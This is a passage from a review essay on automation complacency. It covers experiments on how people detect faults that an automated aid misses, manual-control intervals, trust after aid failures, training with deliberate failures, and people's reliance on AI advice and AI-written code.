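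All three groups detected about 35% of the faults that the automation missed in the first four blocks. Afterwards, the two groups given a manual interval did better than the group without one. Singh and colleagues report an improvement of 21.8% with the scheduled interval and 21.4% with the triggered one. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but they are almost certainly percentage points. One of the papers in Morrison's collection gives an overall benefit of about 62%, which matches the average rise of 21.6 points from 35%. Detection therefore rose to about 57%, but people in the earlier experiment had detected more than 75% of faults by hand.

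The similar results for scheduled and triggered intervals do little to show which is better, because most of the third group probably took over the gauges in block 5, exactly as the second group did. If the aid missed two faults per block, as it had in the shutdown experiment, people had eight to find in the first 40 minutes. They had to find five to avoid the interval, and the average person found about three.

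It is also unclear which part of the interval helped. People had ten minutes of practice at finding faults, with many more to find than usual. They also heard a tone and read a message that drew attention to the gauges, and they saw the arrangement change, which might have weakened a fixed belief about the aid even without practice. No group had the tone and message without the manual work. Moving the gauges is apparently not enough, since Singh and colleagues recount experiments from the 1990s in which the position of the display made no difference to complacency. They concluded that the problem was attention rather than where people had to look on the screen.

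### How long the benefit lasted

In block 6, the first with the aid back on, people who had taken over the gauges found about 60% of the faults the aid missed, and the control group found about 30%. The gap then shrank over the remaining half-hour. If the first group's average of 57% covers all four blocks after the interval, they still found about 55% in the last three, so their decline was probably gentle. These percentages come from very few faults, however. With six people in a group and two missed faults per block, 30% is about four faults out of 12.

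In a separate comparison in Morrison's collection, eight experienced pilots found about 70% of faults by hand and about 55% with the aid on, a much smaller drop than among non-pilots. Expertise seems to have reduced the loss without preventing it. Pilots in another group took over the gauges in block 5 and also benefited, later finding significantly more faults than pilots who had kept the aid throughout.

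Since the benefit faded, the researchers tried repeating the interval. A group of non-pilots took over the gauges in block 5 and again in block 8. They detected more faults after the intervals than before them, and the researchers concluded that repeated intervals could maintain performance over long periods. The experiment lasted two hours at most, so it doesn't show that the benefit would hold over a working week.

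Singh, Parasuraman, Deaton and Molloy repeated the test in 1993 with US pilots and reported that they detected fewer faults before the first interval than during the intervals or after them. The pilots' performance with the aid back on did not differ significantly from their performance by hand. The review gives the benefit as 29%, again with no indication of what the percentage refers to. If these pilots also began at about 55%, a relative increase of 29% would bring them to 71%, close to what the other pilots had managed by hand. An increase of 29 percentage points would bring them to 84%. The relative reading seems more likely, but it cannot be confirmed from the available figures. The review describes comparing the same pilots before and after the intervals and mentions no control group, so ordinary practice may account for some of the improvement.

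More frequent switching is not necessarily better. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, Hilburn and colleagues let people hand a tracking task to a completely reliable computer for two minutes at a time. In other sessions, the computer chose when to switch, following a pattern that another participant had produced, and warned people shortly before each switch. People switched between three and ten times in 20 minutes. In a preliminary analysis, performance got worse as the number of switches rose. The decline was slight whether people or the computer chose the moments, but it was smaller when people did. The task differed from watching gauges, and the periods of automation were much shorter. Still, the result suggests that each time people take a task back, the switch itself harms their performance.

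Hilburn and colleagues also tested whether people should be allowed to refuse a manual interval. When their detection fell below 57%, some participants had to take over the gauges, while others could override the switch to manual control. In early results, the benefit of manual intervals lasted several blocks, and neither rule had a clear advantage.

### Later tests of the same idea

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) published the finding in a journal article, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. They described the same nine-block design, with low detection in all groups for 40 minutes and significantly better detection after a scheduled or triggered manual interval. The design and results are so similar that the article probably reports the original data, perhaps with additions, so it should not count as an independent replication.

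Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce the effect in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*. They randomly assigned 60 people to five groups. Four groups had a manual interval, taking over the gauges halfway through, and used either the original task software or its successor on either a cathode-ray or a flat screen. The fifth used the original software on a cathode-ray screen and had no manual interval. The interval had no significant effect, although detection rates differed significantly between the two versions of the software.

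The 22-point gain is probably an optimistic estimate. The original groups had about six people each, and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. Mouloua co-wrote both the original study and the 2013 one, so unfamiliarity with the procedure is unlikely to explain the null result. That result does not rule out a benefit, however, particularly if the control group had only about a dozen people.

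The effect of manual intervals on where people look is better supported. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues had people do three tasks at once for 90 minutes, with one task automated at one of four levels of reliability. Only some people had planned periods of manual work. Without these periods, people whose aid was perfectly reliable spent less and less time looking at the automated task, and those who trusted the aid more looked at it less. With manual periods, the decline was much smaller.

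Avril and colleagues also included an aid with a reliability of zero, which is effectively a total failure from the first minute. People with this aid looked at the automated task more and more as the session went on. So people can learn from experience to take over monitoring from an aid that is nominally on but does nothing. However, the aid had never worked for these people, so they had no habit of relying on it to overcome.

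### Complacency as learning

By 2000, researchers knew a fair amount about when detection worsened or improved, but had little theory to explain it. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) modeled the operator on a computer. A connectionist model is a network of simple units that learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. If such a network behaves as people do, researchers can explain poor monitoring without assuming that the operator feels self-satisfied, which partly answers the complaint that "complacency" is only a label for the result.

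A single connection is enough to illustrate the principle, although Farrell and Lewandowsky's model has to do much more. Let *w* be the strength of the connection between a gauge going off-centre and the response of pressing a key, and treat it as the chance that the person finds a fault. After each fault, *w* changes according to the rule

*w*(new) = *w* + 0.05 × (*t* − *w*)

where *t* is 1 if the person found the fault and 0 if the aid corrected it. If both miss the fault, *w* stays the same, because the gauge resets and leaves no trace. The 0.05 is an arbitrary learning rate.

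Suppose manual practice leaves *w* at 75%, and the aid then corrects 14 faults in the next ten minutes. With each correction, the person learns a little more that an off-centre gauge needs no response, and *w* falls to about 38%. The person could learn the opposite from the two faults that the aid misses, but only by finding them, which becomes less likely as *w* falls.

When the person takes over the gauges from the aid, they stop learning to do nothing. They now have 16 faults to find every ten minutes, and each one they find raises *w*. If *w* starts at 33%, it reaches about 52% by the end of a ten-minute interval. It falls again once the aid resumes, so the benefit is temporary, as it was in the experiments of the early 1990s.

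A model with one connection is too simple to match people's performance in detail. Its *w* drops to about 27% within ten minutes of the aid's return, whereas people kept much of their improvement for longer. *w* would approach zero if the aid ran for hours, but participants in 1992–93 continued to find about a third of the faults. The rule also gives no advantage to an aid whose reliability alternates, so it cannot explain why the variable group did so well.

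Farrell and Lewandowsky's model reproduces that advantage. It also accounts for the basic drop in detection, the effect of task complexity and the improvement after control returns to the operator. Covering all four with one mechanism is an achievement, because Parasuraman and colleagues had relied on attitudes to explain some of them. But experimenters had published these findings before the model existed, and a flexible network can often reproduce known results. A correct prediction would be a better test. Stader and colleagues found no benefit from manual intervals, which also makes one of the four findings less secure than it seemed in 2000.

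Farrell and Lewandowsky did not include a total failure in their list of findings, but the learning principle can be applied to one. A shutdown gives the person the same training as a manual interval, because the aid corrects nothing and the person has to find every fault. Under the rule above, *w* would rise from 33% to about 52% after ten minutes and 71% after 20. Recovery would be gradual and still incomplete, broadly as it was after the 1992–93 shutdown, though a different learning rate would give different figures.

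If people also learned about the faults they had missed, and *w* rose after those too, it would reach about 70% after ten minutes and 87% after 20. Feedback on misses should therefore speed up recovery. Recovery should also depend more on the number of faults than on elapsed time. Thirty-two faults took 20 minutes in the laboratory, but would take more than seven months in a plant with one fault a week.

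Unlike a single connection, people can respond to an announcement that the aid has stopped before they find any faults. Comparing an announced shutdown with a silent one would therefore test the theory. If detection recovered in one step after an announcement, gradual learning could not be the main reason for slow recovery after a silent failure.

### Practice with an aid that still worked

The main measure of success in the manual-interval experiments was how well people supervised the aid after it came back. The aid still caught seven faults in eight, so even a large improvement by the person added few detections. Before the interval, the person found 35% of the faults the aid missed, and together they caught about 14.7 of the 16 faults in a block. Afterwards, the person found 57%, and together they caught about 15.1. Over the four remaining blocks, this adds up to fewer than two extra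 detections.

If people found 75% of the faults by hand, they caught 12 during the manual interval in block 5, 2.7 fewer than they would have with the aid on. On these figures, the interval caused about one more missed fault than it prevented. The gains would have matched the losses only if people had found about 81% by hand, or if the benefit had lasted for more than an hour. When the aid keeps working, the case for a manual interval is therefore weaker than the improvement in people's own scores suggests.

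None of these experiments switched the aid off permanently after the manual interval, so they do not show whether the improvement carries over to a total failure. If it did, the interval would be much more useful. With all 16 faults left to the person, an improvement of 22 percentage points would mean about three and a half more detections every ten minutes.

Block 5 comes closer to a total failure, because people had to do without the aid for ten minutes after relying on it for 40. Hilburn and colleagues reported that people did much better in that block than they had with the aid on. Forty minutes of poor supervision evidently did not stop them from doing the task once a tone and a message told them to take over. In the shutdown experiment, people with the constant aid recovered only partly, perhaps because they had relied on it for longer or because the shutdown was probably not announced.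 To test whether manual intervals also help, researchers would have to give them to only half the participants and then switch the aid off for everyone.

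## From the first failure to the next: how far performance recovers, 2000 to 2026

Most aids in real use work well for a long time before they fail, so the failure that surprises people is often the first they have seen. If the first-failure effect is real and the later improvement lasts, part of the drop in performance comes from surprise and happens only once, so someone who has experienced one failure should cope better with the next. If the improvement fades once the aid is working again, a single failure gives little protection.

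### Trust after a failure

The usual explanation for the effect is trust. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with faulty pumps. People's trust in the system dropped when a fault occurred and recovered only gradually. Lee and Moray modelled trust as depending partly on the plant's current performance and partly on people's previous trust in it. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), they found that people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant by hand. So someone who doubts their own skill may keep using an aid they no longer trust much.

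To illustrate how slowly trust can return, suppose each correct answer from the aid restores a tenth of the trust still missing. People would regain about 41% of what they lost after five correct answers and about 88% after 20.

If people check an aid less when they trust it more, they should handle the first failure badly, because trust is then at its highest, and do better at a second failure that comes soon afterwards. But if the aid gives a long enough run of correct answers between the two, they should handle the second failure almost as badly as the first.

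People may instead learn from the first failure that this aid can fail, which they had previously only been told. Later correct answers from the aid would not make them forget this, so the improvement should last. Both explanations predict better performance at a second failure that follows quickly, so only a longer gap between failures can distinguish them.

The early evidence for the effect itself was mixed. Merlo, Wickens and Yeh found it when people searched for targets using a cue that sometimes pointed to the wrong place. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found it with decision aids, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. But Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) did not find it when pilots avoided other aircraft using a display that imperfectly predicted where the traffic would go. Pilots could compare the predictions with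 the actual traffic, which may have made wrong ones easier to discount.

Comparing one person's first and second failures is also a weak test, because the person is more practised and more tired by the second, and the two faults may not be equally hard. Tiredness had already made first and second misses harder to compare in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment.

### The same failure as a first or a second one

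A fairer test gives everyone the same failure at the same point in the session and varies only whether they have seen one before. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran such a test with 88 engineering students, who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, a red alarm came on and an aid proposed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis first by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

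The students had spent about four hours learning to identify the faults by hand and had passed a test. The experimenters had also told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. The aid then gave some students 5 correct diagnoses in a row and others 20, before giving everyone a wrong one.

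Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, nine accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail. Reichenbach and colleagues reported the difference as statistically significant. With the usual correction for small counts, it falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.053), so this is decent but not overwhelming evidence for a first-failure effect. About 80% of students rejected the wrong advice even at a first failure, so the whole effect came from a minority.

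Students who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start lost trust in it sharply and needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain it. They kept checking more than other students even after their trust recovered, as expected if they had simply learned that the aid could fail. Over two hours, they looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure, and the gap showed no sign of closing.

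These students may be a special case. They had just learned how to check, had instructions to do so every time, and were close to the maximum even without a failure. People with less training and more to do are the most likely to stop checking. The two students who were fooled by a second failure had both seen 20 correct diagnoses since the first, which fits the trust explanation, but two people are too few to support a conclusion. Among students who had not seen a failure, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more likely to accept a wrong one. Six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20.

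Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. A record of where people click or look therefore overstates how well they are checking.

What people learn from a failure may also be specific to that kind of failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey with 24 people, found that those who had experienced missed alarms during training later overlooked fewer faults but followed wrong diagnoses no less often. A general fall in trust should have reduced both kinds of error.

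### Missing advice and wrong advice

*The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (Clegg, Vieane and colleagues, 2014) came closer to testing total failure than studies in which the aid keeps running but gives a wrong diagnosis. People ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and gave guidance on managing them. After several routine faults, the aid failed just as another fault occurred, and a second failure followed shortly after. People diagnosed and managed the fault significantly worse at the first failure. The researchers had tried to make some participants more attentive beforehand by stressing engagement and accountability. This made comparatively little difference, so telling people to pay attention seems to be a weak defence against a failure they do not expect.

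The same laboratory then tested whether the way an aid fails matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people use a faultless aid for several trials. At the next fault, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid, which provided the manual baseline that the 1992–93 shutdown lacked. Losing the advice made people slower to diagnose the fault and somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy far more. Wickens and colleagues attributed the milder damage from missing advice to complacency, and the greater damage from wrong advice to automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's recommendation instead of examining the evidence.

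The difference makes sense because a missing diagnosis leaves an empty space on the screen, so the person knows that the job is now theirs, while a wrong diagnosis looks exactly like a right one. This is fairly good news about total failures of diagnostic aids, which tend to be obvious. It does not carry over to aids that raise alarms, because these can fail silently.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) measures the harm from wrong advice more directly, by reanalysing experiments in which people answered once alone and again after seeing an AI's advice. In one, 244 people made 24 judgements about art, and the AI was wrong on five of them. On those five, people were right 51% of the time alone and 34% of the time after the advice. In a similar experiment on skin conditions, 223 participants with an average of over 15 years' experience in dermatology saw their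 accuracy fall from 51% to 44% after wrong advice. The specialists' accuracy fell less, but the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. The people who best resisted bad advice about art also tended to do worse when the advice was good, so part of their resistance was a general reluctance to change their minds.

*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* gives the clearest figures for consecutive failures. In this study, which was mainly about tiredness, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people on the life-support simulation at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon. An alarm always announced the fault, so nobody had to notice it unaided. People first dealt with routine faults with the aid's help. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and in the next block it was unexpectedly unavailable.

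| | Aid correct | First failure: wrong advice | Second failure: no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of repairs that were correct | 89% | 17% | 66% |
| Time the oxygen or nitrogen level was out of range | 85 seconds | 177 seconds | 130 seconds |

The failures in the last two columns differed in kind as well as in order, so the rise from 17% to 66% should not be read as recovery alone. Missing advice does less harm than wrong advice even at a first failure, so accuracy would probably have been well above 17% if the aid had vanished the first time. The times are not quite comparable either. The first failure came five minutes before the end of its block and the second four minutes before, so less time could presumably be recorded at the second for anyone who never fixed the fault.

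The figures are better evidence of what people did than of how far they recovered. At the second failure, people took many more diagnostic steps before attempting a repair because they had no suggestion to accept. At the first failure, people tested in the early morning also increased their checking, while the afternoon group treated the wrong advice as they had treated correct advice. Yet the early-morning group's repairs were not significantly more accurate. People who checked more did not reliably understand more, as with the students who opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

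Without a control group, we cannot tell how much of the remaining shortfall at the second failure was due to earlier reliance. People had trained on the simulation for well under an hour, and the aid had correctly diagnosed their practice fault, so 66% may have been the best they could do.

### A chess adviser that got worse

An aid can also stay on but start giving mostly bad advice, a failure between a single wrong answer and a complete stop. Liu identified this kind of failure in a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues. A hundred people made 30 chess decisions each, first choosing a move alone and then making a final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. After the twentieth decision, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

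In the first group, the share of good final moves was .696 over the ten decisions before the change. It fell to .208 over the next five and then rose to .328 over the last five. A score of .208 is about what people would have got by always copying an adviser that was right 20% of the time. By the last five decisions, some of them had evidently begun to overrule it. The average gain of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19) is unlikely to be due to chance.

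The loss came from how people relied on the AI's advice, not from a decline in skill or effort. People gave their first answers before seeing any advice. If the group had become worse at chess or had stopped trying, those answers should have deteriorated too, but Liu compared how they changed in the two groups and found no reliable difference (p = .670).

If the AI had disappeared after the twentieth decision, people would have had only their own first answers, which were no worse than before. A total failure would therefore probably have done this group less harm than the AI's continued advice did.

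The experiment shows that reliance alone can make performance collapse, without any loss of skill. It does not show that reliance never erodes skill, because thirty decisions are far too few for anyone to forget how to play chess. Participants also kept practising, since they had to choose their own move before seeing the AI's. A radiologist or programmer who sees the machine's answer first does not get that practice.

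Liu also counted how many individuals recovered. Of the 48 people in the first group whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse, four (8.3%) regained at least 90% of their own baseline in the last five decisions. That baseline was their performance with a good adviser rather than unaided, so they should not be expected to match it after losing that help. A player who sensibly stopped listening to the AI would return to their own unaided standard, which could be well below .696.

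Five decisions are also too few to measure one person precisely. Someone with a baseline of 70% would need at least four good moves out of five to count as fully recovered, and a player who had truly returned to 70% would manage this only about 53% of the time. If nobody's true rate was above the group's .328, about two of the 48 would still qualify by luck. The data therefore support a small average recovery and make it doubtful that many people recovered fully, but the 8.3% figure is imprecise.

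Part of the delay may come from having to notice that the aid has changed. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with the help of an aid and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. The researchers estimated that for half of the people to report a drop within 100 screens, reliability had to fall by 2.5 percentage points if it started at 75%, and by 4.6 points if it started at 90%.

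The thresholds seem to support the trust explanation, that a good record protects an aid from suspicion, but they don't account for false alarms. Under the fitted model, a typical person had about a 31% chance of reporting a drop when nothing had changed with the 75% aid, and about a 9% chance with the 90% aid. For a drop of ten points, the chances were 91% and 94%. So people with the better aid were slower to report small losses mainly because they were less inclined to report anything, and they were at least as good at recognising larger losses. The chess adviser lost 60 points, so its users had plenty of evidence if they could recognise a bad move.

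### Hidden defects in an AI's code

In these experiments, the aid failed and then either continued to perform badly or was removed. An AI coding agent more often fails on one task and succeeds on the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the work that follows.

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used an agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a defect that made it fail the automatic checks, and one that passed the checks despite a hidden defect. In a billing task, for example, the faulty code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code and run their own examples before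 handing it in.

Overall, they fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a result, or 39%. A visible failure earlier in the same round made no difference on average. The rate was 39% when the hidden defect came first and 40% when it came after the visible failure.

Timing seemed to matter more. People fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. (Together these make 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the published counts is probably off by one.) If this pattern is right, a single good result was enough to undo the effect of the failure, whereas trust took 20 correct diagnoses to recover in the life-support experiment.

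But the 24 tasks came from only 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = .046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The hidden defects also varied in difficulty, with people fixing the hardest 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time. The difference remained after adjusting for this, but the adjustment has limited value with only six people in one group.

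The 1 in 11 is also too low to be explained by fading alertness alone. If a visible failure makes people alert and the alertness then wears off, they should return to their starting rate of about 39%, or about four fixes in 11 tasks. Something else must have lowered the figure, such as chance, harder tasks or less able participants. The 50% rate straight after a failure is only 11 percentage points above the starting rate. The experiment gives some reason to think that alertness after a failure is brief, but the contrast between 50% and 9% probably exaggerates both the alertness and its loss.

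Feedback on people's own mistakes may have had a longer effect. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their own three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this rise. Still, learning that you handed in faulty work is more pointed than watching an agent fail a check. Recalling the results, one participant said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion that people have less reason to hold at work.

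Inattention was only part of the problem. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, people did more checks than were required. The extra checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 tasks people produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. People who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers. When people missed a defect, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Anyone who looked at the gauges of the 1990s at the right moment could see the fault, but finding a defect in code also takes knowledge that a fully alert person may lack.

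### An aid that is gone and an aid that returns

Drivers show the quick return to normal more clearly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator with an automated system that let them watch videos on a tablet. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds and then drove normally again. Half of the participants experienced this early in the drive and the other half late. Trust fell by about a third in both groups. In the early group, which had time to recover, it rose back over several ratings. Drivers looked back at the road as soon as the car swerved, but returned to the video about as quickly once the swerving stopped. By the end of the drive they were watching the road no more than at the beginning.

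Trust and monitoring did not change together in either this experiment or the life-support experiment. The students kept checking after they regained their trust, whereas the drivers stopped their extra monitoring while their trust was still recovering. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The students were instructed to check each diagnosis and could discover a wrong one only by checking. The drivers were allowed to look away, had something pleasant to look at, and could hardly miss the failure. Trust alone does not predict how carefully people watched in either experiment, which is a problem for the standard account of the first-failure effect, in which vigilance fades because trust returns.

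The drivers may also not have done anything wrong, and Moray and Inagaki's objection about the gauges applies to them too. When an aid is working again, every correct result is some evidence that the trouble is over. Whether people relax too soon depends on how likely another failure is and how much harm it would do. It may be reckless for a driver to glance back at the video after one swerve, even if a programmer may reasonably stop rereading every line of a reliable agent's work.

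An aid that has permanently failed produces no more correct results to restore people's trust, and they can no longer rely on it. Once they know it has stopped, they have to find the faults themselves instead of watching for the aid's mistakes. How well they do depends on their skill, their understanding of the system and the time they have. Each fault also gives them a chance to practise, so forgetting the lesson of a failure is a risk mainly with restored aids, whose successes can lead people to relax.

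This limits what the first-failure experiments can show about recovery after a total failure. An improvement between the first and second wrong diagnosis shows that people have become more suspicious, which is of little use when the aid gives no diagnosis at all. The drivers stayed alert only briefly, but that is no reason to think they would drive badly for long if the automation stayed off. The experiments in which advice did disappear suggest a moderate loss at the first fault, much smaller than the loss from wrong advice. But they followed people for only one or two faults after the aid had gone, compared with 32 in the 1992–93 shutdown study. The later studies are therefore more informative about the first few minutes after a failure, while the older one remains the better guide to the next twenty.

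## What training can and cannot do, 2000 to 2026

People usually handle an aid's second failure better than its first, so training might teach them beforehand what they would otherwise learn from the first failure. Whether it does depends on what they practise. They can practise the task by hand, to do it better when the aid stops, or practise working with the aid until supervising it is routine. They can also learn to divide their attention among several tasks, or see the aid fail before they come to depend on it. Nearly all the experiments on such training tested people whose aid was still running.

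### More practice by hand

In 2000, Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman tested whether longer manual practice reduces complacency, using the same three tasks as the 1992–93 experiment. Some participants did all three tasks by hand for 30 minutes and others for 60 before the aid took over the gauges. In their 2008 review, Singh and colleagues report that the extra half-hour did not reduce complacency. People whose aid had constant reliability still found fewer faults than people whose aid varied in reliability.

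Two later reports had similar results. A 2004 experiment by Sharma and Singh found no benefit from extended manual training. In another, published in 2005, people with longer practice reported a lower workload and found slightly more of the faults the aid missed, but the difference in detection was not statistically significant. Indramani Singh co-wrote all three reports, and some may describe the same participants, so they may not be three independent tests.

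These experiments compared some practice with more practice. Recognising an off-centre pointer is easy, and people may have learned nearly all there was to learn in the first few minutes. If so, a second half-hour would add little, however much the first had helped. In work that takes months to learn, such as diagnosing faults in a chemical plant, extra practice might improve performance for much longer.

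### More practice with the aid

Singh, Singh and Saha expected practice with the aid switched on to reduce complacency, and tested this in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (2007). Eighty non-pilots practised by hand for ten minutes and then worked with the aid for either 30 or 60 minutes. Everyone then did an hour-long test in which the aid monitored the gauges. Half of each group had the constant 87.5% aid from 1992–93, and the other half had the variable one.

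| Practice with the aid | Constant aid | Variable aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39.2% | 59.0% | 49.1% |
| 60 minutes | 42.5% | 59.2% | 50.8% |

Each percentage is the share of the aid's missed faults that people found. Doubling the practice added 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +11 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The variable group's advantage was about 18 points, with an interval from roughly 9 to 28.

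That advantage is also much smaller than the 49 points of 1992–93. The newer estimate comes from more than three times as many people, so it is probably closer to the true effect of variable reliability. The instructions differed too. Singh, Singh and Saha told people to pay attention only to tracking and fuel, but also to catch any fault the aid missed. This may have lowered detection in the variable group.

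An extra half-hour of practice with the aid did not measurably worsen detection, although Farrell and Lewandowsky's learning model gives good reason to expect that it would. In the model, people learn to do nothing from each fault that the aid corrects. Perhaps they had learned most of this habit within the first half-hour, in which case both groups would have started the test in much the same state.

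However, people's habits were still changing during the test. Detection fell by 23–40% across the blocks with the constant aid and by 4–5% with the variable aid. So neither length of practice had prepared people to supervise a constant aid for an hour.

Another experiment from the same university, by Singh, Tiwari and Singh, compared the same two lengths of practice among 120 people whose aids had low, moderate or high reliability. In their abstract, they report that high constant reliability increased complacency, but they mention no effect of training. The reliability result agrees with the close replication of the 1992–93 experiment, in which people did badly only when the aid's reliability was both constant and high.

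### Why practice can leave detection unchanged

Longer practice with the aid helped people respond faster to the faults they found and manage the fuel better, but it did not improve their tracking. Singh, Singh and Saha report the fuel result as statistically significant, although their test statistic (F = 3.88) gives p ≈ 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Practice made responses faster without helping people find many more faults, which suggests that it helped them recognise a fault and press the right key but did not make them look at the gauges more often. Looking more often would have increased the number of faults found without making responses much faster. Someone who looks every 15 seconds instead of every 30 finds about twice as many ten-second faults, but on average each fault has still been showing for five seconds when they see it.

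Finding a fault requires a person to look in time and then to recognise what they see, so

detection rate = chance of looking in time × chance of recognising the fault.

A person who looks in time for 35% of faults and recognises 95% of those would detect about 33% of all faults. If practice made their recognition perfect, the detection rate would rise only to 35%. If their recognition stayed the same but they looked in time for twice as many faults, it would rise to about 67%.

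The participants tested by Parasuraman and colleagues missed few faults when they had only the gauges to watch, so they could evidently recognise faults well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also gives attention the central role, both in missed faults and in the acceptance of wrong advice. Practising fault recognition cannot do much about either problem, because that skill is already adequate.

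A total automation failure can reverse training priorities. Suppose the system announces the failure and the operator then looks in time for 95% of faults, but the faults are hard to recognise. An operator who recognises 60% of the faults they look for in time will find 57% of all faults. If practice raises that recognition rate to 80%, the operator will find 76%. Manual practice might therefore be nearly useless for supervising an aid but very useful once the aid has failed.

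When automation fails silently, attention remains the main limit on detection until the operator realises it has failed. Manual practice helps only after that point, unless it also teaches the operator to suspect a failure. The null results for manual practice all come from people supervising a working aid, so they are poor evidence about people who know they have lost one.

### Practice in dividing attention

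If attention is the bottleneck, training should target it. One method is variable-priority training, in which people do several tasks at once while the instructor changes which one matters most. A trainee might give most of their attention to tracking for ten minutes, then to the gauges, then to fuel. Trainees learn how much their performance on each task drops when they neglect it, which they might never discover if told to treat all the tasks equally.

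There is a clearer reason to use the method here than to add another hour of manual work, but little evidence that it protects people who rely on an aid. The instructions in most of the gauge experiments did nearly the opposite, directing people to the manual tasks. A fair test would have to give trained and untrained people the same instructions, because otherwise it would only show that people follow instructions about where to look.

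Training would also have to account for the effort of checking. Operators who check the gauges more often find few extra faults while a good aid is working and many more once it stops, so the most useful skill is quickly adjusting how often to check when the aid's performance changes. A trainer could teach this by varying the aid's reliability during practice and scoring people on how soon they adjust.

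### Experience of the aid failing

Training with deliberate failures has better support. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, engineering students first practised finding faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The experimenters told everyone that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training. These students had to record every fault they noticed and received feedback on their records, so that they would learn of the misses.

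The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and failed to raise an alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% did not respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced misses. The percentages match eight people out of ten and two out of 11, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. Everyone had received the warning, so the difference came from the experience of misses and the feedback that went with it.

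The advantage lasted for only one failure. When the aid missed the thirteenth fault, 22% of the students who had only been warned failed to respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from two in training. Failure training may therefore do no more than let people experience their first failure before they start work, which is very valuable if the first failure at work could kill someone.

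The students who had experienced misses also checked the system more often when nothing seemed wrong. In the last two minutes before a fault, they called up about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the others. This is direct evidence of a change in attention, which the studies of longer practice lack. The change showed no sign of fading over the first nine faults.

However, the change did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found that people who received wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often when no alarm was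 showing.

Distrusting only the function that failed is reasonable, because a fault in one function doesn't imply a fault in another. Trainers therefore have to include a failure of every function that matters. A silent total failure most resembles the missed alarms, because the operator has to find the problem without a warning on the screen. Practice at rejecting wrong diagnoses would probably do little to prepare operators for it.

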